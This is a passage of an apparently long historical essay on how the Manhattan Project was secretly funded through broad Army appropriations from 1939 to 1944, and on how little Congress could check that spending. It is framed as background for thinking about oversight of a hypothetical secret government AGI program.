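# Concealed funding and congressional oversight of the Manhattan Project, and what they imply for a secret AGI program

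## How Congress controls military spending, and why the bomb project did not fit

The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, cost about 2.2 billion dollars between 1940 and 1946. Congress approved the money, but most of it passed through War Department accounts whose names did not reveal the bomb project, and very few legislators knew what the money was for. This history bears on what Congress would know and control if the government secretly set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Judging the wartime arrangement requires knowing how Congress normally controls military spending.

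### The constitutional rule

Article I, section 9, clause 7 of the Constitution forbids anyone to draw money from the Treasury except "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". An appropriation is a law that lets the government spend a stated sum on a stated purpose, so the executive branch needs Congress's permission before it spends. The clause also requires the government to publish "a regular Statement and Account" of all public receipts and expenditures "from time to time".

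The clause's two halves have different histories. Story, in *Commentaries on the Constitution* (1833), traced the first to a committee report at the Constitutional Convention and noted that the delegates added the second at the very end. According to the Heritage Foundation, that addition grew out of an amendment by George Mason of Virginia. Story thought the whole clause was obviously meant to secure "regularity, punctuality, and fidelity" in paying out public money. The National Constitution Center gives the clause greater importance, since Congress defines the reach of federal power when it specifies what public funds may pay for.

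The second half restricts secret spending less than the first, because it sets no deadline and no level of detail. A published account that included a bomb factory under general Army construction would arguably satisfy its wording without revealing the factory.

### An ordinary request in the 1940s

Congress handled military programs through two sets of committees. The military affairs committees wrote laws that authorized a program, usually with a ceiling on its cost. The appropriations committees then decided which authorized programs got money and how much. *Congress and the Army* (1943), a study of Army funding in fiscal years 1934 to 1943, points out that Congress authorized much more spending between the wars than it appropriated, so the appropriations committees made the real decisions.

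A War Department request went first to the Bureau of the Budget, the president's budget office, which trimmed it and included it in a single presidential estimate. Legislators saw the estimate but little of the argument behind it. MountainRunner's *Evolution of American Civil-Military Relations in Four Quotes* (2007) quotes General Walker, the Army's chief of finance, telling a congressional committee in 1924 that once the president had sent his budget to Congress, no War Department official had any right to ask for a dollar more. Walker spoke two decades before the bomb, but the 1921 budget law behind his statement was still in force when it was built.

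The estimate then went to the House Appropriations subcommittee on the War Department, which was in the best position in Congress to examine it. Its members could question officers face to face and ask for the figures behind a total. *Congress and the Army* locates effective control there. But Harris (1951), in *Book Reviews and Notices : The Purse and the Sword*, reviewed Elias Huzar's study of the appropriations committees from 1933 to 1950 and described committees that looked for small savings (the number of Army bands, the number of messengers in the Pentagon) and made little attempt to weigh the military program as a whole. Other committees handled military policy and foreign policy, which further narrowed what the appropriations committees considered.

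After the subcommittee stage, legislators learned less at each step. The full Appropriations Committee usually went over the subcommittee's work "only sketchily and hastily", in the words of *Congress and the Army*. On the House floor, an ordinary member had the bill, the committee's report, the printed hearings and whatever answers the bill's managers chose to give in debate. The Senate committee acted mostly as a court of appeal, so senators heard much about items the House had cut and little about items it had left alone. This mattered later because, if a few people in the House agreed not to question an item, the Senate would not normally have brought it up again.

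The last check was an audit by the General Accounting Office, which Congress had created in 1921 to examine the government's books. The office could compare payments with the law that permitted them. A legislator might learn from its findings that an officer had paid for something outside the terms of an appropriation. But the audit did not assess whether the purchase was worthwhile and came too late to prevent it. The Army's accounts were little help, because they showed Congress how much of an appropriation the Army had committed, but not how much it had spent or when.

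### What the war loosened

The military had some flexibility in how it funded projects even in peacetime, and this became normal practice during the war. In 1935 Congress appropriated nothing directly for naval public works, so the Navy built what it could with money left over from earlier years and an allocation from emergency relief funds, according to a naval history in the Navy Department Library collection.

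The most obvious change was in the size and wording of budget accounts, the named headings in an appropriations act under which Congress votes money and a department spends it. In a 1941 defense appropriation, the U.S. Congress gave the Army's engineers $61,118,970 under the heading "Engineer Service, Army" and described the purpose only as "For Engineer Service, Army". The Air Corps got $204,007,800 in the same form. Readers had to look outside the bill to learn what the money would buy.

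Two years later the wording was fuller and left much more room for discretion. U.S. Congress' *An Act Making appropriations for the Military Establishment* (1943) funded the Army for the year that ended in June 1944. It put $23,655,481,000 for the Air Corps under one heading, which covered everything from bombers to helium to station libraries. Under "Expediting Production", it gave the secretary of war $657,011,000 for equipment, buildings, land, government-owned plants at private factories, the training of civilian workers, and "any other purposes" he judged desirable for speeding military production. He did not need the president's specific approval for each project. The act also freed him from two older statutes, one that required the Army to advertise for bids and one that required it to send Congress detailed estimates before it put up permanent buildings.

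Congress still attended to small details of military spending. The same act limited the War Department's office purchases of newspapers to $3,500, restricted the purchase of margarine, and forbade the Army to employ people overseas to paint war scenes after August 1943. These are the habits Harris described. Charlie Stevenson, a scholar of national security, wrote in a 2024 newsletter about the episode that wartime appropriations bills were lump sums with very few line items. That is true of the large sums, but Congress still attached many instructions to smaller ones.

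The War Department could also move up to 10 percent of one appropriation into another with the budget director's approval, but no receiving account could grow by more than 10 percent. Expediting Production could therefore gain at most about 66 million dollars, far too little to pay for an atomic bomb.

Carrying over old money did more to make the printed figures uninformative. The following year's law, U.S. Congress' *An Act Making appropriations for the Military Establishment* (1944), provided only $100 in new money for Expediting Production. Another section of the act kept the previous year's balances available and merged them into the accounts of the same name, so the $100 was added to whatever remained. The entry did not show that remainder, and a member who read only the entry would have concluded that the program was over. One clue to the amount appeared about twenty pages later, in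 a provision that let the Army's pay account draw up to $6.4 billion in uncommitted balances from Expediting Production and seven other accounts.

Congress had also openly given the secretary of war a fund for confidential spending, under the heading "Contingencies of the Army". In 1943 it let him certify that a payment was "necessary for confidential military purposes", and the government's accounting officers had to accept his decision without examining it further. This arrangement resembled, on a small scale, the secrecy laws that Congress wrote from 1949 onward. The fund held about 22 million dollars, roughly a hundredth of what the bomb would cost.

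In an ordinary year, a member of Congress who did not sit on the subcommittee could read the printed testimony. Closed hearings on the bomb project left members who were not in the room with no testimony to read. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Patterson (1945) explained that he and the Army's chief of staff had testified in closed sessions and off the record, and had mentioned the project to the House subcommittee "in a general way".

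### The project and the people who ran it

The Manhattan Project was meant to build an atomic bomb before Germany could. Two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, had split the uranium nucleus in late 1938. Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* (2010) attributes the first American decision, in October 1939, to President Roosevelt's belief that the country could not risk letting Hitler alone have such a weapon. The main sites were in Tennessee, Washington State and New Mexico, and research took place at universities from Columbia to Berkeley. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes an enterprise that worked much like a large construction company, buying land, hiring contractors and building towns, except that it put hundreds of millions of dollars into unproven processes and did so entirely in secret. In February 1945 Patterson put its workforce at 120,000.

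Franklin Roosevelt authorized the project and, in January 1942, approved making the weapon. Henry Stimson, his secretary of war, answered for it to congressional leaders. General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, connected it to the war plans and vouched for it in closed hearings. Robert Patterson, Stimson's under secretary, supervised the Expediting Production money. Vannevar Bush, an engineer, headed the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the civilian agency that ran the bomb research before the Army took over. General Leslie Groves commanded the Manhattan District, the Army Corps of Engineers organization that ran the project from 1942.

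According to Atomic Archive, the project moved to the Army because it needed the security of one of the armed services, and the Corps of Engineers knew how to build large plants. The move also gave the project access to very large accounts. Patterson's memorandum names the two that paid for it, Expediting Production and Corps of Engineers funds.

### Where the project and the process collided

Congress appropriates money through public laws that state what the money is for, and the bomb project's purpose had to stay secret. Pry (2010), in *The Role of Congress in the Strategic Posture of the United States*, calls the project's culture of secrecy incompatible with the "highly public processes" of normal oversight. This seems right, since Germany would have learned from a published budget line for uranium separation that the Americans thought a bomb was feasible.

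The sites caused the opposite problem, because nobody could hide them. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the government took over thousands of acres and, by Pry's account, gave more than a thousand residents three weeks to leave. Congress normally reviews this kind of spending closely, and the 1943 act even capped the cost of an officer's permanent quarters at $10,000. But whole towns were now being built with no visible line in the budget. Secret hearings did not stop constituents from asking questions, and Patterson reported that members of Congress were hearing from them about the towns, along with rumors of waste and expensive housing.

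The project was far too big for the confidential fund, but its entire cost over several years was less than a tenth of what the Air Corps received in the 1943 act alone. Lump sums that large could hide it, though it would have stood out at once in a peacetime Army budget.

The budget process also assumes that a department can say in advance roughly what a project will cost. Groves later recalled, in a passage that Pry quotes, that the bomb project's size and many uncertainties "made it impossible to budget in advance", and that early on the War Department simply allotted money as he needed it. The way the plants were built supports his account. According to Atomic Archive, the builders froze plant designs on the basis of unfinished research into three separate processes and skipped the pilot-plant stage. A subcommittee that asked the usual questions about cost and completion could not have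 got a reliable answer from anyone, even people cleared to know about the project.

Few witnesses could have given a full answer in any case. Groves confined each working group to its own problem, a practice he called compartmentalization, so most people on the project knew only a small part of it.

Atomic Archive calls the secrecy "a blessing in disguise" because it let managers decide quickly and with little regard for normal political considerations. It surely was a blessing for the managers, but those considerations included legislators asking whether the money was well spent. Counting the absence of such questions as a gain takes only the managers' side into account.

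### Consent, knowledge and checking

Accounts of what Congress did during the war disagree more than the facts require. Pry objects to the claim, in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article, that Congress "was not informed", and argues that the project would have been impossible without congressional help. Both claims can be defended, because helping the project is different from being informed about it.

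Consent to spend is a vote for the money, knowledge of the purpose is an understanding of what the money is for, and the power to check is the ability to inspect the work, get answers about it, and cut or stop it based on the findings. The three tend to come together in ordinary review, because the subcommittee that hears the explanation can also reduce the sum, but the wartime arrangement separated them.

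A hearing in February 1945 shows the separation. The War Department wanted permission to transfer money into Expediting Production, and Patterson told a House subcommittee in closed session that the money was for a highly secret project, undertaken at the president's direction and vital to winning the war. In answer to questions, he said the project had cost $1.2 billion so far, but he refused to answer several others. The subcommittee showed no sign of opposition. Its members were willing to consent, knowing a total and the project's name but not what the project was making. They had no means of checking anything Patterson had said. Patterson's account of the hearing deserves weight because he wrote it within weeks for his own superior, who had no use for a flattering version.

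A better-known but cruder story comes from Senator Millard Tydings, who recalled in 1947 that Marshall had asked the Appropriations Committee for a billion dollars and told it not to ask why, and that the committee had replied by asking whether a billion would be enough. Pry repeats the story to illustrate the no-questions approach. But Tydings was giving the gist from memory after the bomb had succeeded, and Patterson's memorandum shows that at least some members did ask questions.

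Stevenson draws a more favorable conclusion from the wartime record. He sees proof of "knowledge and accountability, despite the necessary secrecy" because at least seven members of Congress had learned key details from Stimson. The briefings do show that these members knew about the project, but accountability would also require that at least one of them could check what Stimson said and act if it was false. Stevenson's note gives no example of either.

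## 1939 to 1943: Paying for the project with money already voted

The House subcommittee that heard Patterson in February 1945 learned the project's name and a total, but during the first three years no member of Congress appears to have learned even that much. Roosevelt and a few officials paid for the work with money Congress had already voted for broader purposes. They planned a new request only when the cost had exceeded the funds the Army's engineers had on hand.

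### Small sums for research

In October 1939 the economist Alexander Sachs brought Roosevelt a letter in which Albert Einstein warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible. According to a Department of Energy history, Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about where to find the money. Over breakfast the next morning he agreed to act, and he set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium. Lyman Briggs, the director of the Bureau of Standards, chaired it, and the Army and Navy each supplied an ordnance officer.

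The two services also supplied the cash. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account, published in August 1945, dates the first transfer to February 1940, when Briggs told the president's aide that the Army and Navy had put up $6,000 for materials. The committee wanted graphite and uranium oxide to measure how many neutrons carbon absorbs, because a pile of uranium and graphite could not sustain a chain reaction if the carbon absorbed too many. By November about $3,200 had been spent on graphite and cadmium. The services could find sums this small within their own budgets, and nothing suggests that anyone told a legislator.

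In June 1940 Roosevelt put the uranium committee under the new National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), which Vannevar Bush chaired and later became part of OSRD. The NDRC's first uranium contract, signed that November, gave Columbia University $40,000 for a year of measurements and experiments. The NDRC approved the contract, but Smyth notes that the money for such contracts came at first from the Army and Navy, not from the NDRC's regular appropriations. A legislator who studied the NDRC's own budget would therefore have missed the uranium work.

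The program grew slowly. In July 1941, after a National Academy of Sciences committee under the physicist Arthur Compton reviewed its military value, the NDRC approved another $267,000. By November there were sixteen projects worth about $300,000, roughly half a percent of the money under a single heading for the Army's engineers in the 1941 appropriation described earlier. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which worked on radar, had an approved budget of several million dollars by then. Even a well-informed appropriations subcommittee would probably not have challenged so small an item as the uranium work.

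### Roosevelt takes over the question of money

On October 9, 1941, Bush met Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace at the White House. He summarized British findings that a bomb was probably feasible and discussed what one might cost and how long it might take. Roosevelt agreed to broaden the work and, in Smyth's account, to pay for it from "a special source". The Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, which draws on Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson's official history *The New World*, says more loosely that Roosevelt indicated he could find a way to finance the project. Neither account identifies the source, and Roosevelt may not have had a particular one in mind.

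Roosevelt let Bush find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but Bush could not go on to production without asking him again. Roosevelt reserved that decision for himself, though in an ordinary program Congress would have had a say in it.

Roosevelt and Bush agreed to limit policy discussions to six people, whom officials came to call the Top Policy Group: Roosevelt, Wallace, Stimson, General Marshall, Bush and James Conant, the president of Harvard and Bush's closest colleague on the project. None of them was a legislator. Wallace presided over the Senate as vice president, but he was not a member of it and did not have to report to it.

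Wallace, Stimson, Bush and Harold Smith, the director of the Bureau of the Budget, held the first meeting about money on December 16, nine days after Pearl Harbor. *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (Bush, 1942) explains that Wallace invited Smith because the group was considering funds. Bush asked for faster work on the physics, engineering plans and pilot plants, and estimated the cost at four or five million dollars. He said the Army should take over when full-scale construction began. Two days after the meeting, the S-1 Committee, the uranium section of OSRD, gave the physicist Ernest Lawrence $400,000 for one separation method, more than the whole program's approved total a month earlier.

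Compton's committee had by then given Bush a much larger estimate of 50 to 100 million dollars for separating enough uranium-235, the form of uranium that a bomb needs. Bush sent the committee's report to Roosevelt in late November, and in January 1942 the president returned it with a handwritten OK and the advice that "you had best keep this in your own safe". The project's most important financial decision so far rested on this private note, which came with no appropriation, so Bush still needed somebody to pay for the plants.

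### The Army's engineers supply the cash

Cost estimates in the spring of 1942 varied widely because nobody knew which method of making bomb material would work. On May 14 Conant counted five methods with about equal chances of success and told Bush that taking them all to production would mean committing 500 million dollars. In a report of June 13, he and Bush recommended a smaller start. Wallace, Stimson and General Marshall approved the report, and Smyth records that Bush sent it to Roosevelt on June 17 and Roosevelt initialed it.

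Histories usually put the sum involved at about 85 million dollars, which is roughly right, though accounts differ slightly. Atomic Archive describes a proposed 1943 budget that gave the Army 54 million dollars, about 60 percent, for engineering, materials and sites, and left OSRD about 30 million for university research and pilot plants. Those shares add up to 84 million, but the 60 percent figure implies a total of about 90 million. An Army officer who read Bush's letter to Roosevelt that June also remembered the figure as 90 million.

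That officer was Colonel James Marshall, who set up the Manhattan District and ran it until Groves took charge in September. In the Nuclear Museum's *Colonel James C. Marshall’s Interview*, recorded in 1965, he described in unusual detail how the Army's money first reached the project. General Wilhelm Styer, a senior supply officer, told him that OSRD's contracts with the universities would run out on June 30 and that Marshall had to find at least $15 million before leaving Washington. Styer believed that the White House had a $200 million presidential discretionary fund. Marshall made inquiries and heard that the fund had nothing available for a project like this.

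Styer sent Colonel Marshall to General Eugene Reybold, the chief of engineers, to request $15 million and allow no questions. Reybold telephoned Styer's superior, General Brehon Somervell, and reported that a crazy man at his desk wanted a check and would not say what it was for. Somervell told him to hand over the money and "quit asking questions". Nobody in Reybold's office could sign a check for more than $5 million, so Marshall suggested three checks of $5 million each. The finance staff refused and fetched a first lieutenant from the Finance Department who had authority to sign for the full amount. Marshall delivered the check to OSRD around lunchtime.

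He told this story 23 years later and got some details wrong. He thought, for instance, that the Carnegie Foundation financed OSRD, and he could not remember whether the check was made out to him or to Bush. But an official document from 1942 supports his main point. According to the project's leaders, the entire 85 million dollars had come from construction funds under the chief of engineers by that December. The June budget had assigned about 30 million dollars to OSRD, a civilian agency, but the Army's engineers were apparently paying that share along with their own. Colonel Marshall's check would have covered half of OSRD's share.

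The Corps of Engineers was a good place to hide money. Styer explained that General Marshall preferred it to the Ordnance Department or the Chemical Warfare Service because people would expect those two to be working on a new weapon. The Corps routinely ran construction through engineer districts. Colonel Marshall's previous district, in Syracuse, was handling about 250 million dollars of work when he left, nearly three times the bomb project's first budget. In a memoir passage reprinted in Isegoria's *It was much less than our total over-all spending* (2025), Groves wrote that when he took the job he understood the project would cost less than 100 million dollars, and that the Army's construction program spent more than that in a normal week.

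Colonel Marshall also recalled Styer's list of the people who knew about the project in June 1942. It named eight people and mentioned "one or two others". All of them were in the White House, the War Department or the Army, except Wallace, and none was a member of Congress.

### What "as required" meant

Groves said that the War Department allotted money as he needed it. The money came from large sums that Congress had already voted for Army construction, which the chief of engineers controlled. When a bill or a contract came due for the bomb project, he released part of the money on a superior's order. The project did not have to justify a yearly total in advance, and Congress did not have to vote again.

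Part of the reason was timing. Roosevelt approved the June report about two weeks before the new fiscal year began on July 1, and the Army's ordinary estimates had long since gone to Congress. A supplementary request was possible, but someone would have had to explain it to Congress.

The larger difficulty was that any estimate would soon have been wrong. Stimson and the other policymakers had created the Military Policy Committee in September to direct the project. Its *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), which Bush, the chairman, sent to Wallace, Stimson and General Marshall on December 15, gave a new estimate of about 400 million dollars for the whole program, including operation. The report added that nobody could estimate the exact amount "even approximately because of the many completely unknown factors".

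The committee gave two reasons for the increase. First, the scientists had thought in June that 5 to 10 kilograms of material would explode, but by December they believed that a bomb needed at least about 15 kilograms to explode and about 25 to be efficient. Producing a succession of bombs would therefore take much bigger plants. Second, the planners had hoped to narrow four production methods to one or two within six months, but they did not dare go below three. The diffusion plant would cost about 150 million dollars, the plutonium piles 100 million, a small electromagnetic plant 10 million and the heavy water plants 20 million. These came to 280 million dollars, and the rest had to cover raw materials, operation and unforeseen costs.

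The committee's December total of 400 million dollars included the 85 million already made available, leaving 315 million still to find. Some accounts instead describe the 400 million as an addition to the original 85 million. Roosevelt approved the expanded program on December 28, according to Gosling's history.

The committee proposed two ways to bridge the gap. The president could provide money from funds he controlled, or the chief of engineers could sign contracts for more than he had available. The committee formally recommended the second. The chief of engineers would pay the bills from any funds he controlled, and the president would include at least 315 million dollars in his estimates to Congress early in 1943 to reimburse him.

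The project's leaders expected to ask Congress for money, but under their plan the government would sign the contracts before Congress voted, and they did not propose telling legislators what the $315 million was for. The Army appropriations act of 1943 contained no line for the project. If all $315 million came from the $657 million that the act gave Expediting Production, the project made up nearly half of that account.

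OSRD stopped financing the project on May 1, 1943, when the Manhattan District took over its research contracts. From then on, the Army ran the laboratories as well as the plants.

### Controls inside the executive branch

Secrecy from Congress would have mattered less if officials outside the project had examined its spending closely. The budget director, the comptroller general and the secretary of the Treasury had jobs that might have allowed them to do so.

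Harold Smith, the budget director, knew about the project by December 1941, when he heard a figure of four or five million dollars. The following June, the project's leaders submitted a report asking for many times as much. Smyth's history lists only Wallace, Stimson, General Marshall and Roosevelt as having approved it. Smith may well have discussed the larger sums with Roosevelt in private, but he had no technical staff who could have told him whether a diffusion plant was worth 150 million dollars.

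It is uncertain whether Lindsay Warren, the comptroller general and head of the General Accounting Office (GAO), agreed to a special audit arrangement for the bomb project in these years. An ordinary audit would not have uncovered much. In GAO's *Interview With Ted B. Westfall*, a 1987 oral history, one of the interviewers describes the office's work before the postwar reforms as basically "an auditing of vouchers". A voucher shows who received a payment, how much it was and which appropriation it came from. An auditor who checked the $15 million check could have confirmed that the engineers had the money and that the right officer had signed. The finance staff had insisted on both points without knowing what they were paying for.

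The purchase of foreign uranium was more irregular. The Nuclear Museum reports that the project moved tens of millions of dollars into Groves's personal bank account, from which he paid for a worldwide survey of uranium deposits and for the ore-buying program that the United States and Britain formed in 1944. According to the museum, the aim was to keep the money secret and "to avoid congressional oversight". That motive would be serious, because most explanations of the project's secrecy concern Germany or, later, the Soviet Union. But the museum was writing decades later, and its claim about motive needs support from a wartime document. Whatever the motive, an auditor would have seen money going to Groves and little sign of what he bought.

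There is also a story that Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked what some of the uranium money was for and the War Department refused to tell him. That would fit what happened to Reybold, but it is only an anecdote until a letter or diary entry from the time confirms it.

Most of the remaining supervision came from people who were themselves running the project. Bush chaired the Military Policy Committee and sat on the Top Policy Group, to which it reported. Groves was the committee's executive officer. One review from further outside the project came in November 1942, when a committee of industrial engineers examined all the production methods from a manufacturing standpoint. They backed diffusion as the best overall bet and judged the electromagnetic method impractical at its existing capacity. Their criticism was useful and influenced the December plan. But their task was to advise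 on how to build a bomb quickly, and it didn't include judging whether the country should spend the money.

Groves thought the supervision was too loose. In Manhattan Project Voices' *General Leslie Groves's Interview Part 4*, he recalled seeing no reason to report his trouble with the barrier, the porous material the diffusion plant depended on, to a superior who did not want to hear about it. He said the arrangement suited him, but that nobody in his superior's position should have let him "go freewheeling". Groves had little to gain from admitting this, so it is more credible than his general praise for the project's management.

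### Was the spending lawful?

Most of this spending was probably legal. An 1809 statute required departments to spend appropriated money only on the purposes for which Congress had voted it, but the Army's accounts described those purposes so broadly that few purchases could fall outside them. Land, roads and factories were a natural use of the engineers' construction money, whatever the factories made. Atomic bombs were munitions, even if no legislator had them in mind, and from July 1943 the legal case was stronger still because the wording of the Expediting Production account left the choice of purposes largely to the secretary of war.

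The check for OSRD is harder to defend, since it apparently used construction money to pay for university physics. The War Department could reasonably have argued that the research was needed to design the plants, but the same argument would justify charging almost any research to a construction account as long as somebody hoped to build something with the results.

The plan of December 1942 raised a different problem. The Antideficiency Act prohibited officers from committing the government to pay more than Congress had appropriated unless another law allowed it, and the committee wanted the chief of engineers to come close to doing so. He could have kept total spending within what Congress had voted by borrowing from his other construction projects to cover the contracts. To sign contracts beyond everything he held, he needed separate legal authority, which the president's approval alone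 could not create. The most likely source was the First War Powers Act of December 1941, in which Congress let the president free war contracts from many of the usual rules. It is debatable whether those included the rule against committing money Congress had not yet provided.

The committee also wanted the government to protect contractors against any loss from the work. According to the *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, there was a very slight chance of an accident that would destroy all life over a large area, and people might bring claims for other injuries many years later. Companies could hardly have accepted such risks on their own. But an unlimited promise could have cost the Treasury more than the plants did, and Congress had no opportunity to cap it.

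Congress had chosen to write broad appropriations, knowing that they gave the secretary of war wide discretion, and it could have demanded detailed estimates. This is a good defense of the payments' legality. It is a weaker defense of the officials' accountability, because legislators who grant discretion can normally ask afterwards how the department used it. No one in Congress could ask whether three production methods were too many, or why the estimate had risen from $85 million to $400 million in six months. Colonel Marshall had raised a similar objection on his first evening, having just watched the cost of a single TNT plant climb from $78 million to $128 million. When he asked how anyone could develop four untried processes for $90 million, Styer told him that this was Marshall's problem.

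The people in charge expected to answer for the money eventually. Groves said that if he had not produced a bomb, "it would have been a terrible affair". The prospect of an investigation after the war may have made him careful, but such an investigation could not have recovered the money or stopped a failing plant in 1943.

Congress could put pressure on these officers when it knew of something to complain about. Colonel Marshall recalled that in 1943 a congressional committee held up Styer's promotion to lieutenant general for about three months because its members were annoyed at how fast Somervell had risen. Styer then sat on the Military Policy Committee and was helping to direct the War Department's most expensive high-risk project, but the legislators apparently did not know this.

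## 1944: Seven congressional leaders are told, and the requests are disguised

By early 1944 the bomb project needed more money than the War Department could draw from funds Congress had already approved. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a government history of the secrecy around the bomb, puts the need at $600 million or more for fiscal year 1945, which ran from July 1944 to June 1945. The December 1942 estimate for the entire program had been $400 million.

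Until then the project had drawn mainly on two budget accounts, first the engineers' account, Engineer Service, Army, under Roosevelt's original directive, and later Expediting Production as well. Groves wrote that these two supplied most of the project's money before July 1945. This worked well as long as the project took a modest share of them. But $600 million was too much to raise that way, so the department would have to ask for money with the bomb in mind.

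That request would break Groves's compartmentalization rule, which gave nobody access "solely by virtue of his commission or official position" and which he applied to members of Congress as he did to officers and cabinet officials. But he could keep legislators out only while the project didn't need their votes. The project's leaders were also starting to think about who would run atomic energy after the war, which they could hardly settle without Congress. They consulted Roosevelt, who told Stimson, Bush and General Marshall to brief the leaders of both parties in both chambers.

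The shortage of funds explains the timing of the approach to Congress better than fear of a German bomb does. That fear dated from 1939, and no one had gone to Congress because of it in 1942 or 1943. The New York Times podcast episode *The Shadowy Story of Oppenheimer and Congress* (2024) gives the fear as the reason. In it, Catie Edmondson, a congressional reporter who researched how Congress paid for the bomb, says Roosevelt and his advisers went to Congress because they had become anxious that Germany would get the bomb first. She cites a one-line note in which Roosevelt asked Bush whether he had the money.

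### The meeting in Rayburn's office

On February 18, 1944, Stimson, Bush and Marshall met House Speaker Sam Rayburn, a Texas Democrat, in his office. John McCormack, the Democratic majority leader, and Joseph Martin, the Republican minority leader, joined them.

Stimson went through the project's history, its cost to date and the total it would need. According to Groves's 1962 memoir, quoted by Pry, Stimson also covered the money still available, the construction program and an approximate schedule for finishing the work. Bush explained the science and how destructive an atomic weapon was likely to be. Marshall described how atomic bombs might fit into the strategy for winning the war. The National Counterintelligence Center does not list Groves among those present, so his account is presumably based on what the others told him.

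The three legislators agreed at once. They thought the cost was high but worth paying, and they promised to find a way to get the requests through committee without revealing what the money was for. Bush called the meeting "most reassuring". According to Groves, the leaders also said that the War Department need not explain further to the Appropriations Committee. The committee's members were not at the meeting and had not agreed to forgo an explanation.

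Rayburn and his colleagues now knew what the bomb was, roughly what it would cost and roughly when it might be ready. No legislator before them had known as much, but they had little means of judging any of it. Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, a 2024 interview with Edmondson, mentions that Rayburn had never heard of Bush before the meeting. Bush's reputation therefore could not have counted for much with him, though Bush was the only person there who could vouch for the science. Marshall's reputation did count with Rayburn, who later ranked him with Robert E. Lee and thought that he, not Eisenhower, should have become president. Edmondson compares Marshall's presence to administrations now bringing an admired foreign leader to the Capitol when they want an aid package.

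The timing also made it hard to refuse. The big plants had been under construction since 1943, so refusing in February 1944 would have left half-finished factories in Tennessee and Washington State, and the leaders would have taken the blame if Germany got a bomb. Neither Groves nor the National Counterintelligence Center records the legislators asking whether a smaller program would do, or what would happen if one of the production methods failed. Those questions were still open inside the project in 1942, when an answer from Congress might have changed the plans.

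### The Senate meeting in June

In June, nearly four months later, Stimson and Bush gave the same briefing to four Senate leaders: Alben Barkley, the Democratic majority leader; Wallace White, the Republican minority leader; Elmer Thomas of Oklahoma, the Democratic chairman of the appropriations subcommittee on the military; and Styles Bridges of New Hampshire, the subcommittee's senior Republican. Four Democrats and three Republicans in Congress had now received the full briefing.

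The budget calendar probably explains the delay. The House took up appropriations first, so the Senate had little reason to look at an item until the House had dealt with it. By June the Army's bill for the coming year was close to passage.

General Marshall was out of town for the Senate briefing. Pry lists him among the men who briefed all seven legislators, but the National Counterintelligence Center says that Major General George Richards, the War Department's budget officer, took his place in the Senate. Edmondson told Statecraft that Stimson's diary mentions his disappointment that Marshall could not come. The diary is better evidence than Pry's 2010 summary because Stimson kept it at the time, and he had no reason to invent the absence.

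Thomas described the Senate meeting in his memoir, *Forty Years a Legislator*, which Edmondson found at the Library of Congress. Barkley telephoned him, told him to come to the majority leader's office in an hour and warned him not to tell anyone where he was going. There, Stimson said that the United States was working on a bomb that could do as much damage as 10,000 tons of any known explosive. He added that the Germans were working on the same weapon and that whoever got it first would win the war. Thomas, who had never heard of fission, was astonished.

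Thomas wrote this down long afterwards, so the wording is not reliable, but the figure of 10,000 tons may well be what Stimson or Bush told him. When Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, he compared the bomb to 20,000 tons of TNT, and newspapers across the country printed that number. If Thomas had been filling gaps in his memory from the press, he would probably have written 20,000.

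Stimson's account of Germany matched what the War Department believed. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, Allied intelligence in early 1944 suggested that the Germans might be far along. But in November, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German program was nowhere near a bomb. The seven leaders had agreed to keep questions away from the project partly because they thought it was in a close race. The National Counterintelligence Center does not describe anyone later telling them that the race was over, or asking whether they still thought the arrangement was necessary.

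Stimson recalled that the four senators were "very much impressed" and promised their help and "absolute silence". Edmondson, who has read the officials' side of the correspondence, thinks the officials' respect for Congress was partly for show. They spoke to the legislators of an equal branch of government, but in her paraphrase, they told each other that they needed money and supposed they had to tell Congress something. The timing fits her account, since officials had spent four years on the project without briefing these leaders and then briefed them in the year they needed new votes.

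### The Rayburn procedure

Groves's memoir gives the clearest description of what the House leaders arranged. The War Department would tell Rayburn in advance how it planned to insert the bomb's funding into the appropriations bill, and Rayburn would tell McCormack and Martin. The three would then tell a few appropriators that they had discussed the matter with Stimson and General Marshall, and that these items "should not be questioned". Other members would hear only the most general reasons for the special treatment, if any.

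Under this procedure, Rayburn, McCormack and Martin knew what the money was for and where it was in the bill. The appropriators they spoke to knew which items to leave alone, but did not need to know why. Everyone else could read the items but had no reason to question them.

The House members who knew about the bomb were party leaders, and none of them sat on the subcommittee that questioned the Army about its budget. In the Senate, Thomas and Bridges knew, and they ran the equivalent subcommittee. But the Senate's review was weaker, because senators spent most of their time on items the House had cut, and the House was not going to cut this one. The House members responsible for examining the money had to rely on their leaders' word, and by early 1945 one of them, Albert Engel of Michigan, was no longer willing to do so.

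In a 1949 book that Pry quotes, Bush wrote that Congress put billions into the bomb because its members had confidence in their leaders, and the leaders trusted Stimson. He argued that a good politician's main skill is judging whom to trust, and that this skill lets a small-town lawyer oversee an army without military expertise.

This argument has some merit. Legislators can never check most of what experts tell them, and it was reasonable to rely on Stimson, a Republican who had also been secretary of war under President Taft. But under ordinary oversight, a member can find out that his trust was misplaced from an auditor's report, a rival service's complaint, or a witness whose figure does not match last year's. The Rayburn procedure removed most of these checks. If Stimson had been misinformed about the cost or the chances of success, the leaders would have passed the mistake on in good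 faith. Bush was also describing a success in which he had played a large part, and he would have found the same argument harder to make if the plants had failed.

### The request in the fiscal 1945 bill

In the usual account, which Edmondson follows, Congress then hid $800 million for the bomb in the Army's appropriations bill, under the heading Expediting Production. She found the heading in a printed report of the hearing on the bill, with a short explanation about getting modern weapons to the troops quickly. The report even covered horses and donkeys for the campaign in Italy. Members discussed the training of air cadets and the ratio of officers to maintenance staff in the air forces at length, but nobody asked about Expediting Production.

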